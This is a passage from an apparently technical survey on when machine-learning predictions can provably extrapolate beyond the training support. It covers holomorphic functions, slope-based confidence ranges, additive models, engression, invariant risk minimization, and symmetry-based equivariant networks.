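Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove that stable extrapolation can nevertheless extend far beyond the training range for some functions of many, even infinitely many, variables. The functions are holomorphic (analytic in complex variables) and bounded by 1 on a region of complex space. Training inputs are uniformly distributed on [−1, 1] in each variable, and test inputs may come from anywhere in a larger box.

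The proof measures how smooth the function is in each variable. Let bᵢ be a weight for variable i, and let B be a fixed bound. The function must be holomorphic on every product of ellipses whose half-widths aᵢ along the real axes satisfy Σ(aᵢ − 1)bᵢ ≤ B, so a smaller bᵢ requires a larger region of holomorphy in variable i. The weights must decrease quickly enough, which makes the function smoother in later variables. A number p between 0 and 1 describes how fast they decrease, with smaller p for faster decrease. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error with m training examples then shrinks like m^(1−1/p), which is 1/m for p = 1/2.

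The same rate holds off the support if the test box extends no further than ½(r + 1/r) in every variable, where r = (1 + B/Σbᵢ)^(p/(2−p)). For p = 1/2 and B/Σbᵢ = 7, r is 2 and the limit is 1.25. A ratio of 7 means that the function stays holomorphic and bounded out to 8 in every variable at once, which is a strong smoothness assumption for a 25% extension. But in 100 variables, a test box extended to this limit has about five billion times the volume of the training box, so almost every input drawn uniformly from it lies off the support.

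Adcock and colleagues call this a blessing of high dimensionality. In one variable, the error on the support falls exponentially as the degree rises, and stable extrapolation slows this to a power law. With very many variables, the error on the support already follows a power law, so extrapolating to the larger box need not slow the rate. The guarantee also tolerates errors in the data, with some loss of accuracy. For p = 1/2, if the data errors are at most χ, the guaranteed accuracy is about χ^(2/3), so data errors of 0.001 give an accuracy of about 0.01, again ignoring constants.

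These results show what is possible in principle. The polynomial estimator would have to solve a separate least-squares problem for every candidate set of terms on a long list. The neural networks in the theorem are built by hand to imitate polynomials and perform no better. Holomorphy is a reasonable assumption for the solutions of many differential equations as functions of their parameters, but not for a rule that labels pictures as stars or moons, because its output jumps from one label to the other.

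### Ranges with a confidence level

A designer who cannot justify a particular slope limit may still believe that the function behaves no more extremely outside the support than inside it. Pfister and Bühlmann (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) formalize this assumption. In the first-order version, the slope in each direction, at every input, must lie between the smallest and largest slopes in that direction on the support. Higher-order versions restrict higher derivatives in the same way. If the observed slopes lie between 1 and 2 and f(1) = 3, then f(1.5) lies between 3.5 and 4, a quarter of the width that the Lipschitz bound allowed. If the observed slope is constant, the only possible value is the one on the extended straight line. In general, each point of the support gives an upper and a lower limit on f(x), and the range runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper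 limit.

Both ends of the range depend only on how f behaves on the support, so they are identifiable even when f(x) is not. An analyst can estimate them from data and attach a margin of error to each. For a 95% confidence interval, the analyst sets the lower limit so that it has a 2.5% probability of exceeding the true lower end, and the upper limit so that it has a 2.5% probability of falling below the true upper end. The analyst can find these margins by refitting the model on many resampled copies of the data. If the assumption about slopes holds, the interval contains f(x) at least 95% of the time in large samples. On the support, the two ends coincide and the result is an ordinary confidence interval.

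An interval for a single new outcome works similarly but uses quantiles. With 80% coverage, it runs from the lower end of the range for the 10% quantile to the upper end of the range for the 90% quantile. For a single guess, Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint of the range minimises the worst-case expected squared error, as it did for a pair of candidates. They also divide the width of the range by the standard deviation of the noise to get an extrapolation score. In the example, the width is 0.5, so a noise standard deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and ignorance of the function matters more than the noise.

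They tried the intervals on two datasets, predicting the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown and the age of abalone from their physical measurements. They split each dataset into eight parts in two ways, at random and by size (crown area or shell length), and predicted each part from the other seven. Standard 80% intervals had good coverage on the random splits, but their coverage was too low on some of the splits by size. The extrapolation-aware intervals did about as well on the random splits and avoided the low coverage on the splits by size, but they were somewhat too wide.

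### What data on the support can test

No sample can confirm any of these assumptions off the support, because adding a large enough bump to the function there violates the assumption without changing the data. So if a function f satisfies the assumption and a test wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, the test also rejects f with the bump only 5% of the time.

Data can refute some of the assumptions, though. A slope of 3 anywhere on the support rules out a slope limit of 2, clear curvature rules out a straight line, and a fall rules out an increasing function. Refutation is less useful where extrapolation is unstable. An analyst may find no sign of a tenth-degree term and settle on degree 9, but a term of 0.001·T₁₀, which would probably go undetected in 10,000 noisy examples, changes the value at x = 2 by 262. No finite sample can refute analyticity alone, because some polynomial passes through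 any finite set of points with distinct inputs, and polynomials are analytic. But data can refute a numerical bound on the function in a given ellipse, because the bound determines how fast the coefficients of f in Chebyshev polynomials must shrink.

Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption relates how f behaves outside the support to how it behaves inside. If the support is a single interval, data from it cannot contradict the assumption, because f could always continue along its tangent at each end. Data from both sides of a gap in the support can contradict it. For example, if every slope on the support is 1, but f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 5 on either side of a gap, the slope must reach 2 somewhere in the gap. The same data refute the rule that f continues along its tangent, because the tangents from the two sides do not meet. Pfister and Bühlmann call such conditions "uncheckable" but read the good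 coverage on trees and abalone as evidence that theirs held in both datasets. That is a fair reading for the sizes measured, since holding back the largest trees tested whether the assumption would have worked for someone who had seen only smaller ones. The assumption remains untested for trees larger than any in the dataset.

Information about the function outside the support can also come from anchor functions, each of which lies within a known distance of the true function in the region of interest. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) adds them to noisy samples, on the premise that the samples alone leave extrapolation under-determined. A trusted physical model could serve as an anchor. If the assumed distance is too small, it may exclude the true function, and samples from the support cannot reveal the mistake.

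## Proofs that use how the data are generated

The proofs so far restrict the shape of the intended function, for example to polynomials or to functions no steeper than some bound. A designer who cannot justify such a restriction may still know something about how the data were generated, such as that two causes act separately or that random variation affects the input before the function is applied. Such knowledge can make values off the support identifiable for functions of almost any shape.

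### Missing combinations

Suppose that a crop's yield depends on whether a farmer irrigates (a = 1 or 0) and whether the farmer fertilizes (b = 1 or 0). If the two effects simply add up, then f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), and three combinations fix the fourth:

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0).

If the two effects add, yields of 5 tonnes with neither treatment, 6 with irrigation alone and 7 with fertilizer alone imply 8 tonnes with both. Adding an interaction term c·a·b to the function changes none of the three observed yields, because the term is zero whenever a or b is zero, but it changes the yield with both treatments to 8 + c. Every value of c fits the data equally well, however many fields the farmer measures under these three conditions.

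*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact rule for larger tables. Let each row stand for a value of a and each column for a value of b, and link two observed cells if they share a row or a column. Cells connected by a chain of links form a group. Additivity determines a missing cell if and only if its row and its column both contain cells from the same group. To find the value, follow a path of linked cells from the row to the column, alternately adding and subtracting the values where the path turns, as in the sum above. If the observed cells form two groups, we can raise u by any constant on the rows of one group and lower v by the same constant on its columns. This changes no observed value, but it changes the cells where a row of one group meets a column of the other.

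The reduction in the number of observations needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Six inputs with ten values each have a million combinations, and determining an additive function on all of them takes at least 55 observations. By Mahajan and colleagues' bound, about 1,900 combinations drawn at random are enough with 90% probability.

Data can refute additivity wherever they include all four corners of a rectangle in the table, because additivity requires the two diagonal sums to be equal. An interaction confined to the missing cells does not affect the observed data.

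Dong and Ma (2022) earlier proved a version for general distributions in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*. A sum of arbitrary functions, each acting on its own features, extrapolates to new joint distributions if the distribution of each function's features changes little and the features are not close to redundant. The usual name for prediction on every combination of separately observed values, Cartesian-product extrapolation, comes from *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023).

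Mahajan and colleagues use the same arithmetic to classify pictures. Waterbirds, a standard test collection, shows water birds and land birds against water or land. Suppose that the training set has no water birds on land. Mahajan and colleagues assume that, apart from a normalizing constant, the logarithm of the probability density of a picture is a sum of one term for the bird and one for the background. Then

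p(x | water bird, land) ∝ p(x | land bird, land) · p(x | water bird, water) / p(x | land bird, water),

and all three densities on the right are identifiable. They removed each of the four groups in turn and measured accuracy on whichever group a classifier handled worst. Ordinary training averaged 43% and their method 79%. However, an older correction for unbalanced groups reached 77%, so Waterbirds offers little evidence for the additive assumption in particular. On photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the other attribute, the margin was wider, at 82% against 68% for the best alternative.

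### Noise that reaches past the boundary

Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's method for increasing functions, depends on where the noise enters. In the usual model, Y = g(X) + η, outcomes at inputs up to 1 depend only on the values of g up to 1. If Y = g(X + η), an input of 1 with noise of 0.3 produces the outcome g(1.3). A prescribed dose might work this way, since the body responds to the amount absorbed, which varies.

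In this example, the inputs go up to 1, the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and the true function is g(x) = eˣ. The analyst does not know g and reconstructs it in three steps.

1. The noise has median 0 and g is increasing, so the median outcome at input x is g(x). This gives g at every input up to 1.
2. At x = 0.5, the 75th percentile of the outcomes is 2.12. That is also the median outcome at x = 0.75, so the 75th percentile of the noise must be 0.25. Since 0.5 + η never exceeds 1, the same comparison gives every other percentile of the noise.
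3. At x = 1, the 75th percentile of the outcomes is 3.49, so g(1.25) = 3.49. The largest possible outcome there is 4.48, so g(1.5) = 4.48.

The data therefore determine g up to 1.5, although no input exceeds 1. Shen and Meinshausen prove this in general for nonlinear, strictly increasing, twice-differentiable functions. The limit is the largest input plus the largest noise, so noisier data allow extrapolation further. Engression trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of outcomes at each input, because a network that fits only the average or the median discards the information used in the last two steps.

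The range of inputs over which a prediction is identifiable depends on the quantity being predicted. The median outcome is identifiable up to an input of 1.5, but the 90th percentile at x is g(x + 0.4), so it is identifiable only up to 1.1. The mean at any input above 1 depends on values of g beyond 1.5, so it is only partially identified. If the slope of g never exceeds L, the extrapolation uncertainty of the mean at 1.2 is 0.02L, compared with 0.2L for a method that ignores the noise distribution.

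With unbounded noise, g is identifiable everywhere, but estimating it can require very large samples. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, an outcome as large as g(2) at input 1 requires a noise draw five standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million observations.

Data on the support can show that the noise assumption is false. Under Y = g(X + η), the curve for each percentile is the median curve shifted sideways, so outcomes must spread out more where g is steeper. A curved median with constant spread therefore rules out the model. With few distinct inputs, though, the violation can go unnoticed. Shen and Meinshausen consider a quadratic with noise added afterwards and data at only two inputs. If the true curve is x + x² and the inputs are 1 and 2, engression converges to the straight line 4x − 2, which matches the true curve at both inputs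 and is consistent with the constant spread. At x = 4 it predicts 14 instead of 20. Least squares is worse, because infinitely many quadratics fit the data equally well and its error at x = 4 can be arbitrarily large. Still, engression's good fit at 1 and 2 does not confirm that the noise assumption holds at other inputs.

Shen and Meinshausen trained networks on the quarter of an air-quality dataset with the lowest hydrocarbon readings and predicted nitrogen oxides for the rest. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range, whereas predictions from least-squares networks of the same design varied widely.

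### Actions outside the range tried

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, use noise to predict the average effect of an action that nobody has yet taken. Their action A shifts an intermediate variable Z, and Z determines the outcome Y:

Z = M·A + V,  Y = ℓ(Z) + U.

M is an unknown matrix, ℓ is an unknown function, and U and V are noise terms that may be correlated with each other but not with A. The effect of A on Z must be linear, and V must be able to take any value.

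Let the training actions lie between −1 and 1, let M = 1 and ℓ(z) = z², and let V have mean 0 and variance 1. We want the average of Y at A = 3, which is outside the training support. Regressing Z on A gives M, and the residual is V. A second regression fits Y as a function of Z plus a function of V, where the function of V absorbs whatever U and V have in common. This gives ℓ at every value of Z that A = 3 can produce, because those values also occur in training. For example, Z = 3 occurs when A = 1 and V = 2. Averaging ℓ(3 + V) over V then gives 3² + 1 = 10.

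Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two models of this form can agree on the average outcome of every action in the support and disagree elsewhere, so regressing Y on A alone is not enough to determine the average outcome outside the support. Unbounded noise also matters, because if V never exceeded 0.5 in size, the data would determine ℓ only between −1.5 and 1.5, but the average outcome at A = 1.2 would depend on ℓ at inputs up to 1.7.

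Often we observe only something Z produces, X = g₀(Z), such as a camera image of a machine whose internal state is Z. For this setting, Saengkyongam and colleagues train an encoder, a network that converts X into a few numbers, under two constraints. It must be invertible, and the average of its output must change linearly with the action over the training range. They prove that, under regularity conditions on g₀, V and the range of A, an encoder satisfies both constraints if and only if its output is Z up to an affine transformation, which may rescale, mix and shift the components. Recovering Z up to such a transformation is enough, because a linear effect remains linear after it. An encoder that returned Z³ in the example would violate the linearity constraint, because its average at action a is a³ + 3a plus a constant.

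If Z is observed, a curved effect of the action within the training range shows up in the first regression. If Z is hidden, the curve can be detected only when no invertible encoder can make it linear. In both cases, the data cannot rule out that the effect levels off just beyond the largest action tried. In simulations where the assumptions held, the method extrapolated almost perfectly from training actions between −1.2 and 1.2, and less well from narrower ranges. An ordinary network trained to predict Y from A failed to extrapolate.

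### Interactions from one input at a time

The farmer's three combinations could not reveal an interaction, but Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) prove in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* that noise inside the function can reveal one, even if every observation has at most one nonzero input. Laboratories often have such data because testing drugs one at a time is much cheaper than testing every combination.

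In this model, the outcome is a sum of separate effects fⱼ(xⱼ) and interaction terms of the form gₖ(βₖ·x + hₖ(ε)), where βₖ·x is a weighted sum of the inputs and ε is a single draw of Gaussian noise. For example, let Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), with data only where x₁ or x₂ is zero. The median outcome is e ≈ 2.72 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, and 1 when both are 0. Additivity would predict a median of 4.44 when both are 1, but the true median is e² ≈ 7.39. The data already contain that value, since x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and ε = 1 also give e². The analyst can tell an interaction term from a separate effect by the spread of outcomes. A separate effect f₁(x₁) shifts all outcomes at x₁ by the same amount, so any change in their spread along the axis must come from an interaction term.

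Šola and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, single-input data determine the whole distribution of outcomes at every combination within the observed ranges. They assume that all the functions are analytic, the noise is unbounded, and each gₖ is a sum of exponentials multiplied by polynomials, but not itself a polynomial. They also assume that any two interaction terms involve different sets of inputs and that the noise grows at a different rate in each.

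An example with four drugs shows why the growth rates matter. Compare

exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε) + exp(x₃ + x₄ + ε)  and  exp(x₁ + x₃ + ε) + exp(x₂ + x₄ + ε).

If only one drug has a nonzero dose t, both formulas give exp(t + ε) + exp(ε), whichever drug it is. With drugs 1 and 2 both at dose 1, the formulas give medians of 8.4 and 5.4. The single-drug data therefore do not determine which drugs interact. The theorem does not apply because the same noise enters both terms.

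Tests on real drug combinations were mixed. On a screen of 38 anticancer drugs, Šola and colleagues trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and predicted 358,560 combinations. Their mean squared error, relative to the variance of the training outcomes, was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for a purely additive network and 1.48 for engression. On a larger screen with 1.4 million single-drug measurements, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 compared with their model's 0.82. Only the measured combinations could show which model was better. Šola and colleagues recommend out-of-sample tests to judge how many interaction terms to include, because single-input data are a poor guide.

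### Familiar objects in unfamiliar settings

For images, a designer may know which kinds of change don't affect the label. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models an image as x = g(c, s), where g is invertible, c determines the label and s covers everything else, such as the background or camera angle. A test image has a value of c that is familiar from training and a value of s outside the training support, and the learner may use this one unlabelled image. If the learner can recover c, a classifier trained on c gives the right label.

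When s may affect every pixel, as the camera angle does, Kong and colleagues assume that c takes finitely many values and that s has not moved too far. Let D be the smallest distance, at the edge of the support, between images of the right class and images of any other class. Let J be the fastest rate at which images change with s. An image whose s lies a distance δ from the support is within Jδ of an image of the same class inside the support. If δ is at most D/(2J), no other class can produce the image with a smaller shift, so the learner should choose the class that needs the smallest shift. With D = 10 and J = 2, this works for shifts up to 2.5. A cat seen slightly from the side is still recognizably a cat, while a view from behind may not be. J limits how fast images change, like the slope limit in the previous section, and training images cannot confirm either limit outside the support.

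If s affects only a few pixels, no limit on the distance is necessary. For example, a cow pictured on the Moon still counts as a cow. The remaining pixels must determine c by themselves, which they don't when a 7 loses its top stroke and looks like a 1. They must also depend on each other strongly enough, as the parts of a cow do, for the learner to identify which pixels the change did not affect.

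In simulations with two classes, the method reached 69% to 78% accuracy under large shifts of both kinds, while a model trained only on the source data scored roughly at chance. Each figure comes from 50 test images and is uncertain by about six percentage points, so the experiment supports the method but is a weaker test of the predicted effect of distance.

### Several training environments

Kong and colleagues assume that the label depends on c alone. But if every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background predicts the labels as well as the animal does. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) propose collecting data in several environments and keeping only the relationships that are stable across them. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, so the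 learner should not rely on it.

Their numerical example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y equal to X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions of Y are as follows.

| Inputs used | First environment | Second environment | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00·X₁ | 1.00·X₁ | 10 and 20 |
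| X₂ | 0.95·X₂ | 0.98·X₂ | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09·X₁ + 0.91·X₂ | 0.05·X₁ + 0.95·X₂ | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Ordinary training relies on X₂ because using X₂ cuts the error by a factor of more than ten. But X₂ is only a consequence of Y. If someone sets X₂ to 1,000, the rule that uses both inputs predicts more than 900, although Y is usually within 10 of zero. Only the rule based on X₁ has the same coefficients in both environments, and pooling the data would hide this. Requiring the coefficients to be the same rules out the other two rules, even though they fit much better.

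Invariant risk minimization generalizes the requirement by looking for a representation of the input, such as the features computed by a network, on top of which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. The practical version penalizes a network whenever rescaling its output would lower its error in one of the environments. For the usual losses, the condition requires only that the average target for each value of the representation be the same across environments where their supports overlap. The predictor is still undetermined at values that no environment produces.

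The environments also have to be numerous and varied enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with labels +1 and −1. Some features have a fixed relationship to the label, while dₑ others have a relationship that changes with the environment. When the input is a linear function of these features, invariant risk minimization recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more than dₑ environments. With dₑ or fewer, it relies on the features whose relationship to the label changes.

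Suppose two unstable features have unit variance, and their means for the label +1 are (1, 2) in one environment and (2, 1) in the other, with opposite signs for the label −1. The sum of the two features has mean 3 for the label +1 in both environments, so it looks stable, and it improves the predictions. In a new environment where the means for the label +1 are (−1, −2), the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with means (−1, 0.5) would have shown that the sum is unstable, and no other combination of the two features would have looked stable across all three environments.

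In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) find that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss natural invariances even with unlimited data and can do worse than ordinary training in new environments. They also find that it is very sensitive to which data are sampled.

For inputs that depend nonlinearly on the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a result similar to the non-uniqueness theorem. They show that some predictor almost matches the invariant one on the training environments and satisfies the penalty almost perfectly, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly all inputs from any environment whose means are far enough from the training means. If the unstable features in that environment have the opposite relationship to the label, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The construction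 works because Gaussian samples concentrate around their means, so changing the predictor far from the training means hardly affects its results on the training environments.

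## Proofs that use symmetry

Invariant risk minimization needs data from several environments to identify stable relationships. Sometimes a designer already knows one, for example that rotating a photograph doesn't change what it shows. The designer can then use the intended function's values on the support to infer its values at some inputs off the support, without restricting the function's shape on the support.

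### Groups and orbits

A **group** is a set of transformations that includes leaving everything unchanged, the reverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members one after the other. The rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group because any two in succession equal one of the four, and each can be undone by one of the four, as a rotation of 270 degrees undoes one of 90. A smaller group has two members that act on numbers, one leaving x unchanged and the other changing x to −x.

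The **orbit** of an input contains every input that the group can produce from it. Under x → −x, the orbit of 2 is {2, −2}, and the orbit of 0 is {0}. Under quarter-turns, the orbit of a photograph contains the photograph in each of its four orientations. Two orbits are either identical or have no input in common.

A function is **invariant** if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. It is **equivariant** if f(gx) = g·f(x), where the g on the right stands for a prescribed change in the output. Under x → −x, even functions such as x² are invariant, and odd functions such as x³ are equivariant because their output changes sign with the input. Christie and Aston (2022), in *Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance*, give the example of reflecting a photograph of a horse, which leaves the label "horse" unchanged but reflects the horse's outline. Rotating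 a molecule leaves its energy unchanged but rotates the forces on its atoms.

### The orbit lemma

Suppose that the intended function f and the predictor h are equivariant under the same group, with the same prescribed changes in output, and that h(x) = f(x) at every x in the support. Then for every such x and every g in the group,

h(gx) = g·h(x) = g·f(x) = f(gx).

The outer equalities hold because both functions are equivariant, and the middle one because they agree on the support. So f and h agree on every orbit that meets the support.

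Invariance and the data do not determine f on an orbit that does not meet the support. Adding 1 to f at every input in such an orbit gives another invariant function that fits the data equally well. For rotations and reflections, the change can also be smooth, with a copy of the earlier bump around each input in the orbit. The only exceptions are inputs that a transformation leaves in place. For example, an odd function must satisfy f(0) = −f(0), so it is 0 at 0 whatever the data are.

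In a simple example, all the inputs are above 0 and the outputs are y = x. An odd function that fits these data equals −2 at x = −2, and an even one equals 2. Both also fit held-out data from above 0 perfectly. If the inputs lie only between 1 and 3, knowing that f is odd determines its values between −3 and −1, but not at 0.5 or 5. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) reports a similar simulation, in which imposing a reflection symmetry on data from x > 0 improves predictions at x < 0 without worsening them above 0.

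The group determines which inputs the lemma covers. With quarter-turns, upright photographs determine the labels of photographs lying on their side or upside down, but not of photographs tilted by 45 degrees. With the group of all rotations, data on molecules in a single orientation determine the function in every orientation.

Extrapolation by symmetry is stable, whereas a polynomial's error of 0.001 on the support could grow to 70 outside it. Rotations and reflections of the output preserve distances, so the distance between h(gx) and f(gx) equals the distance between h(x) and f(x), and the error is the same at every input in an orbit. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves this for models that predict how a physical scene will change, and cautions that the symmetry transfers the error without reducing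 it. In one experiment, the model's squared error was about 43% of the squared error from predicting no change, in both familiar and unfamiliar orientations.

### Building a symmetry into a predictor

To use the lemma, a designer needs a predictor that is symmetric at every input, whatever its weights. One way to get it is to share weights. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. For a one-dimensional signal s and a filter ψ, the output at position x is Σ s(y)ψ(y − x), summed over all positions y. If the signal moves by t, the output becomes

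Σ s(y − t)ψ(y − x) = Σ s(y)ψ(y − (x − t)),

which is the old output at x − t. Moving the input therefore moves the output by the same amount. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give this proof and show that it fails for rotations. A filter that responds to vertical edges, for instance, will not respond to the same edges once a quarter-turn has made them horizontal.

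Group convolution applies each filter in all four orientations. Turning the image and the filter together doesn't change the sum of products, so a turned image gives the same response to the turned filter as the original image gave to the original filter. If the four responses at the centre of an image are 5, 1, 0 and 2, a quarter-turn of the image changes them to 2, 5, 1 and 0. Later layers combine the responses with weights that depend only on the difference in orientation, so turning the image still only moves the responses round. Adding them up at the end gives 8 in either case, so the output is invariant. *Fast, Expressive SE(n) Equivariant Networks through Weight-Sharing in Position-Orientation Space* (2023) cites a theorem that every linear equivariant layer must be a group convolution.

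Group convolution takes more computation as the group grows, and there are infinitely many rotations in three dimensions. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) describes networks that handle all of them by using vectors as internal features. These networks need special nonlinear steps because the usual one, replacing negative numbers with zero, is not equivariant. It leaves (1, 1) unchanged but turns its half-turned copy (−1, −1) into (0, 0). Multiplying a whole vector by a factor that does not depend on its direction is equivariant.

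Another way is to average any function φ over the group. Under x → −x, the average ½(φ(x) + φ(−x)) is even, and ½(φ(x) − φ(−x)) is odd. Averaging after training can worsen the fit to the data. Suppose a trained φ fits y = x perfectly above 0 but gives 5 at x = −2, and the true function is even. The average is then 3.5 at both 2 and −2. The total squared error at the two inputs falls from 9 to 4.5, consistent with a result Christie and Aston prove for averaging over a true symmetry. But the squared error at x = 2, where there are data, rises from 0 to 2.25. The lemma no longer applies, because the averaged function does not fit the data on the support. Training the averaged function itself avoids this problem. For large groups, where a full average takes too much computation, *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) averages over a smaller set of transformations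 chosen for each input.

A designer can also move each input into a standard pose before the network processes it, and reverse the move on the output if necessary. Under x → −x, the standard pose of x can be |x|. The predictor φ(|x|) is then even, and for nonzero x, sign(x)φ(|x|) is odd. In both cases, φ receives only positive inputs, for which it has data. But according to *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024), no rule can consistently assign a single pose to a symmetric input. For example, an image that looks the same after a half-turn has two equally good upright poses. Lippmann and Hamprecht add that nearly symmetric inputs can make predictions change abruptly. If a tiny dent determines the pose of an almost perfect sphere, a dent somewhere else gives a completely different pose.

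Data augmentation changes the training distribution and leaves the predictor unrestricted. The designer adds transformed copies of the examples with matching outputs. To teach a network that a function is odd, for example, the designer adds (−x, −y) for every example (x, y). The support then includes every orbit that intersected the original support, so unlimited data determine the function on the same inputs as the lemma does. But the added outputs come from the designer's assumption, so a good score on transformed held-out examples shows only that the network has learned that assumption.

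The learned symmetry is also approximate, and Perin and Deny (2024) note in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* that it may not hold outside the training distribution. If the original inputs lie between 1 and 3, a network trained on augmented data may give 7 at x = 5 and −4 at x = −5. If a network with built-in oddness gives 7 at x = 5, it must give −7 at x = −5, although the data determine neither value.

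### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

A designer may assume a symmetry that the intended function lacks. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, classify assumed symmetries by where they take the inputs in the support. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, apply the same distinction to each input x and transformation g separately:

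- The symmetry is **correct** if gx is in the support and f(gx) = g·f(x).
- It is **incorrect** if gx is in the support but f(gx) differs from g·f(x).
- It is **extrinsic** if gx is off the support.

If a digit classifier is invariant under half-turns, the symmetry is correct for 0, which still looks like 0 when rotated. It is incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, because the training data contain no upside-down 4s.

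The 2022 paper treats the true function as undefined off the support, and the 2023 paper assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution. Under these assumptions, an extrinsic symmetry never forces an error. Here, however, the intended function has a value off the support, so an extrinsic symmetry can be right or wrong there. A wrong one causes errors once the model is used on such inputs.

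An incorrect symmetry causes errors on the support itself. An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the most probable label in that orbit. It then gets inputs with other labels wrong, and their total probability over all orbits is the 2023 paper's lower bound on the error rate, which holds for any amount of training data. Suppose that a classifier is invariant to half turns, that the ten digits are equally common, and that a half-turned 6 is identical to a 9. The 6s and 9s make up 20% of the data, and the classifier gets half of them wrong whichever label it chooses, so its error rate is at least 10%. If 15% of the digits were 6s and 5% were 9s, its best choice would be to label them all 6, and the bound would be 5%.

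On real printed digits, a network invariant under quarter-turns and reflections reached 92.5% accuracy, slightly above the 90% that the bound allows. Wang and colleagues suggest that in some fonts a turned 9 differs a little from a 6. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, go further and treat 6 and 9 as different digits that merely look alike. On their reading, a 6 remains a 6 when turned, and the classifier errs by ignoring orientation, which is a useful clue when all the digits are upright. The two readings differ only if the shapes are distinguishable, because if a turned 6 matched a 9 exactly, no function of the image could label both correctly.

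For numerical outputs, the expected squared error of an invariant predictor is at least the variance of the true function within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. Suppose f(x) = x, the inputs are 2 and −2 with equal probability, and the predictor is even. The predictor must give the same output at both inputs, and the best choice is 0, with a squared error of 4. For equivariant predictors, the bound works in the same way after undoing the prescribed change in each output.

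Now suppose that 99% of the inputs are 2 and 1% are −2. The best even predictor gives 1.96 at both. Its expected squared error is 0.16, but its squared error at −2 is 15.7. As the share of inputs at −2 falls to zero, so does the bound, while the error at −2 rises to 16. When the share reaches zero, the symmetry is extrinsic, and the predictor fits the data perfectly despite being wrong at −2.

An extrinsic symmetry can still make learning easier or harder on the support. It often helped in the 2022 paper's experiments. The 2023 paper gives an example in which it hurts a linear classifier on four points in three dimensions. Suppose that (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) have one label, and (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) have the other. The sign of the third coordinate separates them, but a linear classifier that is invariant to flipping that sign cannot use the third coordinate. No straight line separates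 the labels in the other two coordinates, so this classifier gets at most three of the four points right. A more flexible invariant classifier could fit all four.

### Testing a symmetry with data

Data from a support cannot rule out a symmetry if every transformation in the group, except the identity, moves every input in the support outside it. Each orbit then contains at most one input from the support, so the rule h(gx) = g·f(x) extends any function f on the support to a symmetric function h without assigning two outputs to the same input. Since h and f agree on the support, no test there can distinguish them, even if f is asymmetric elsewhere. For example, any curve on inputs between 1 and 3 extends to both an even function and an odd one. Likewise, we cannot tell from upright photographs whether a quarter-turn changes a label.

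A hypothesized symmetry can be tested when transformed inputs land near observed ones. Christie and Aston transform an observed input, find the nearest observed input to the result, and compare the outputs. If the symmetry holds, the outputs should differ by no more than noise and a known limit on the slope allow. Suppose y = x on both sides of 0, the slope limit is 2, and the hypothesis is that f is even. Reflecting the observation (1, 1) gives the point (−1, 1), and the observation with the nearest input is (−0.9, −0.9). The slope limit allows the outputs to differ by 0.2, so the actual difference of 1.9 is strong evidence against evenness. If there were no data below 1, the nearest observed input to −1 would be 1 itself, and the limit would allow a difference of 4, so the comparison would be almost useless. Their proof that the test eventually detects a false symmetry assumes that the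 data cover the whole input space.

Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, go further and prove that an algorithm can discover an unknown symmetry from data if the symmetry belongs to a known finite group. They too assume that inputs are drawn from the whole space on which the group acts.

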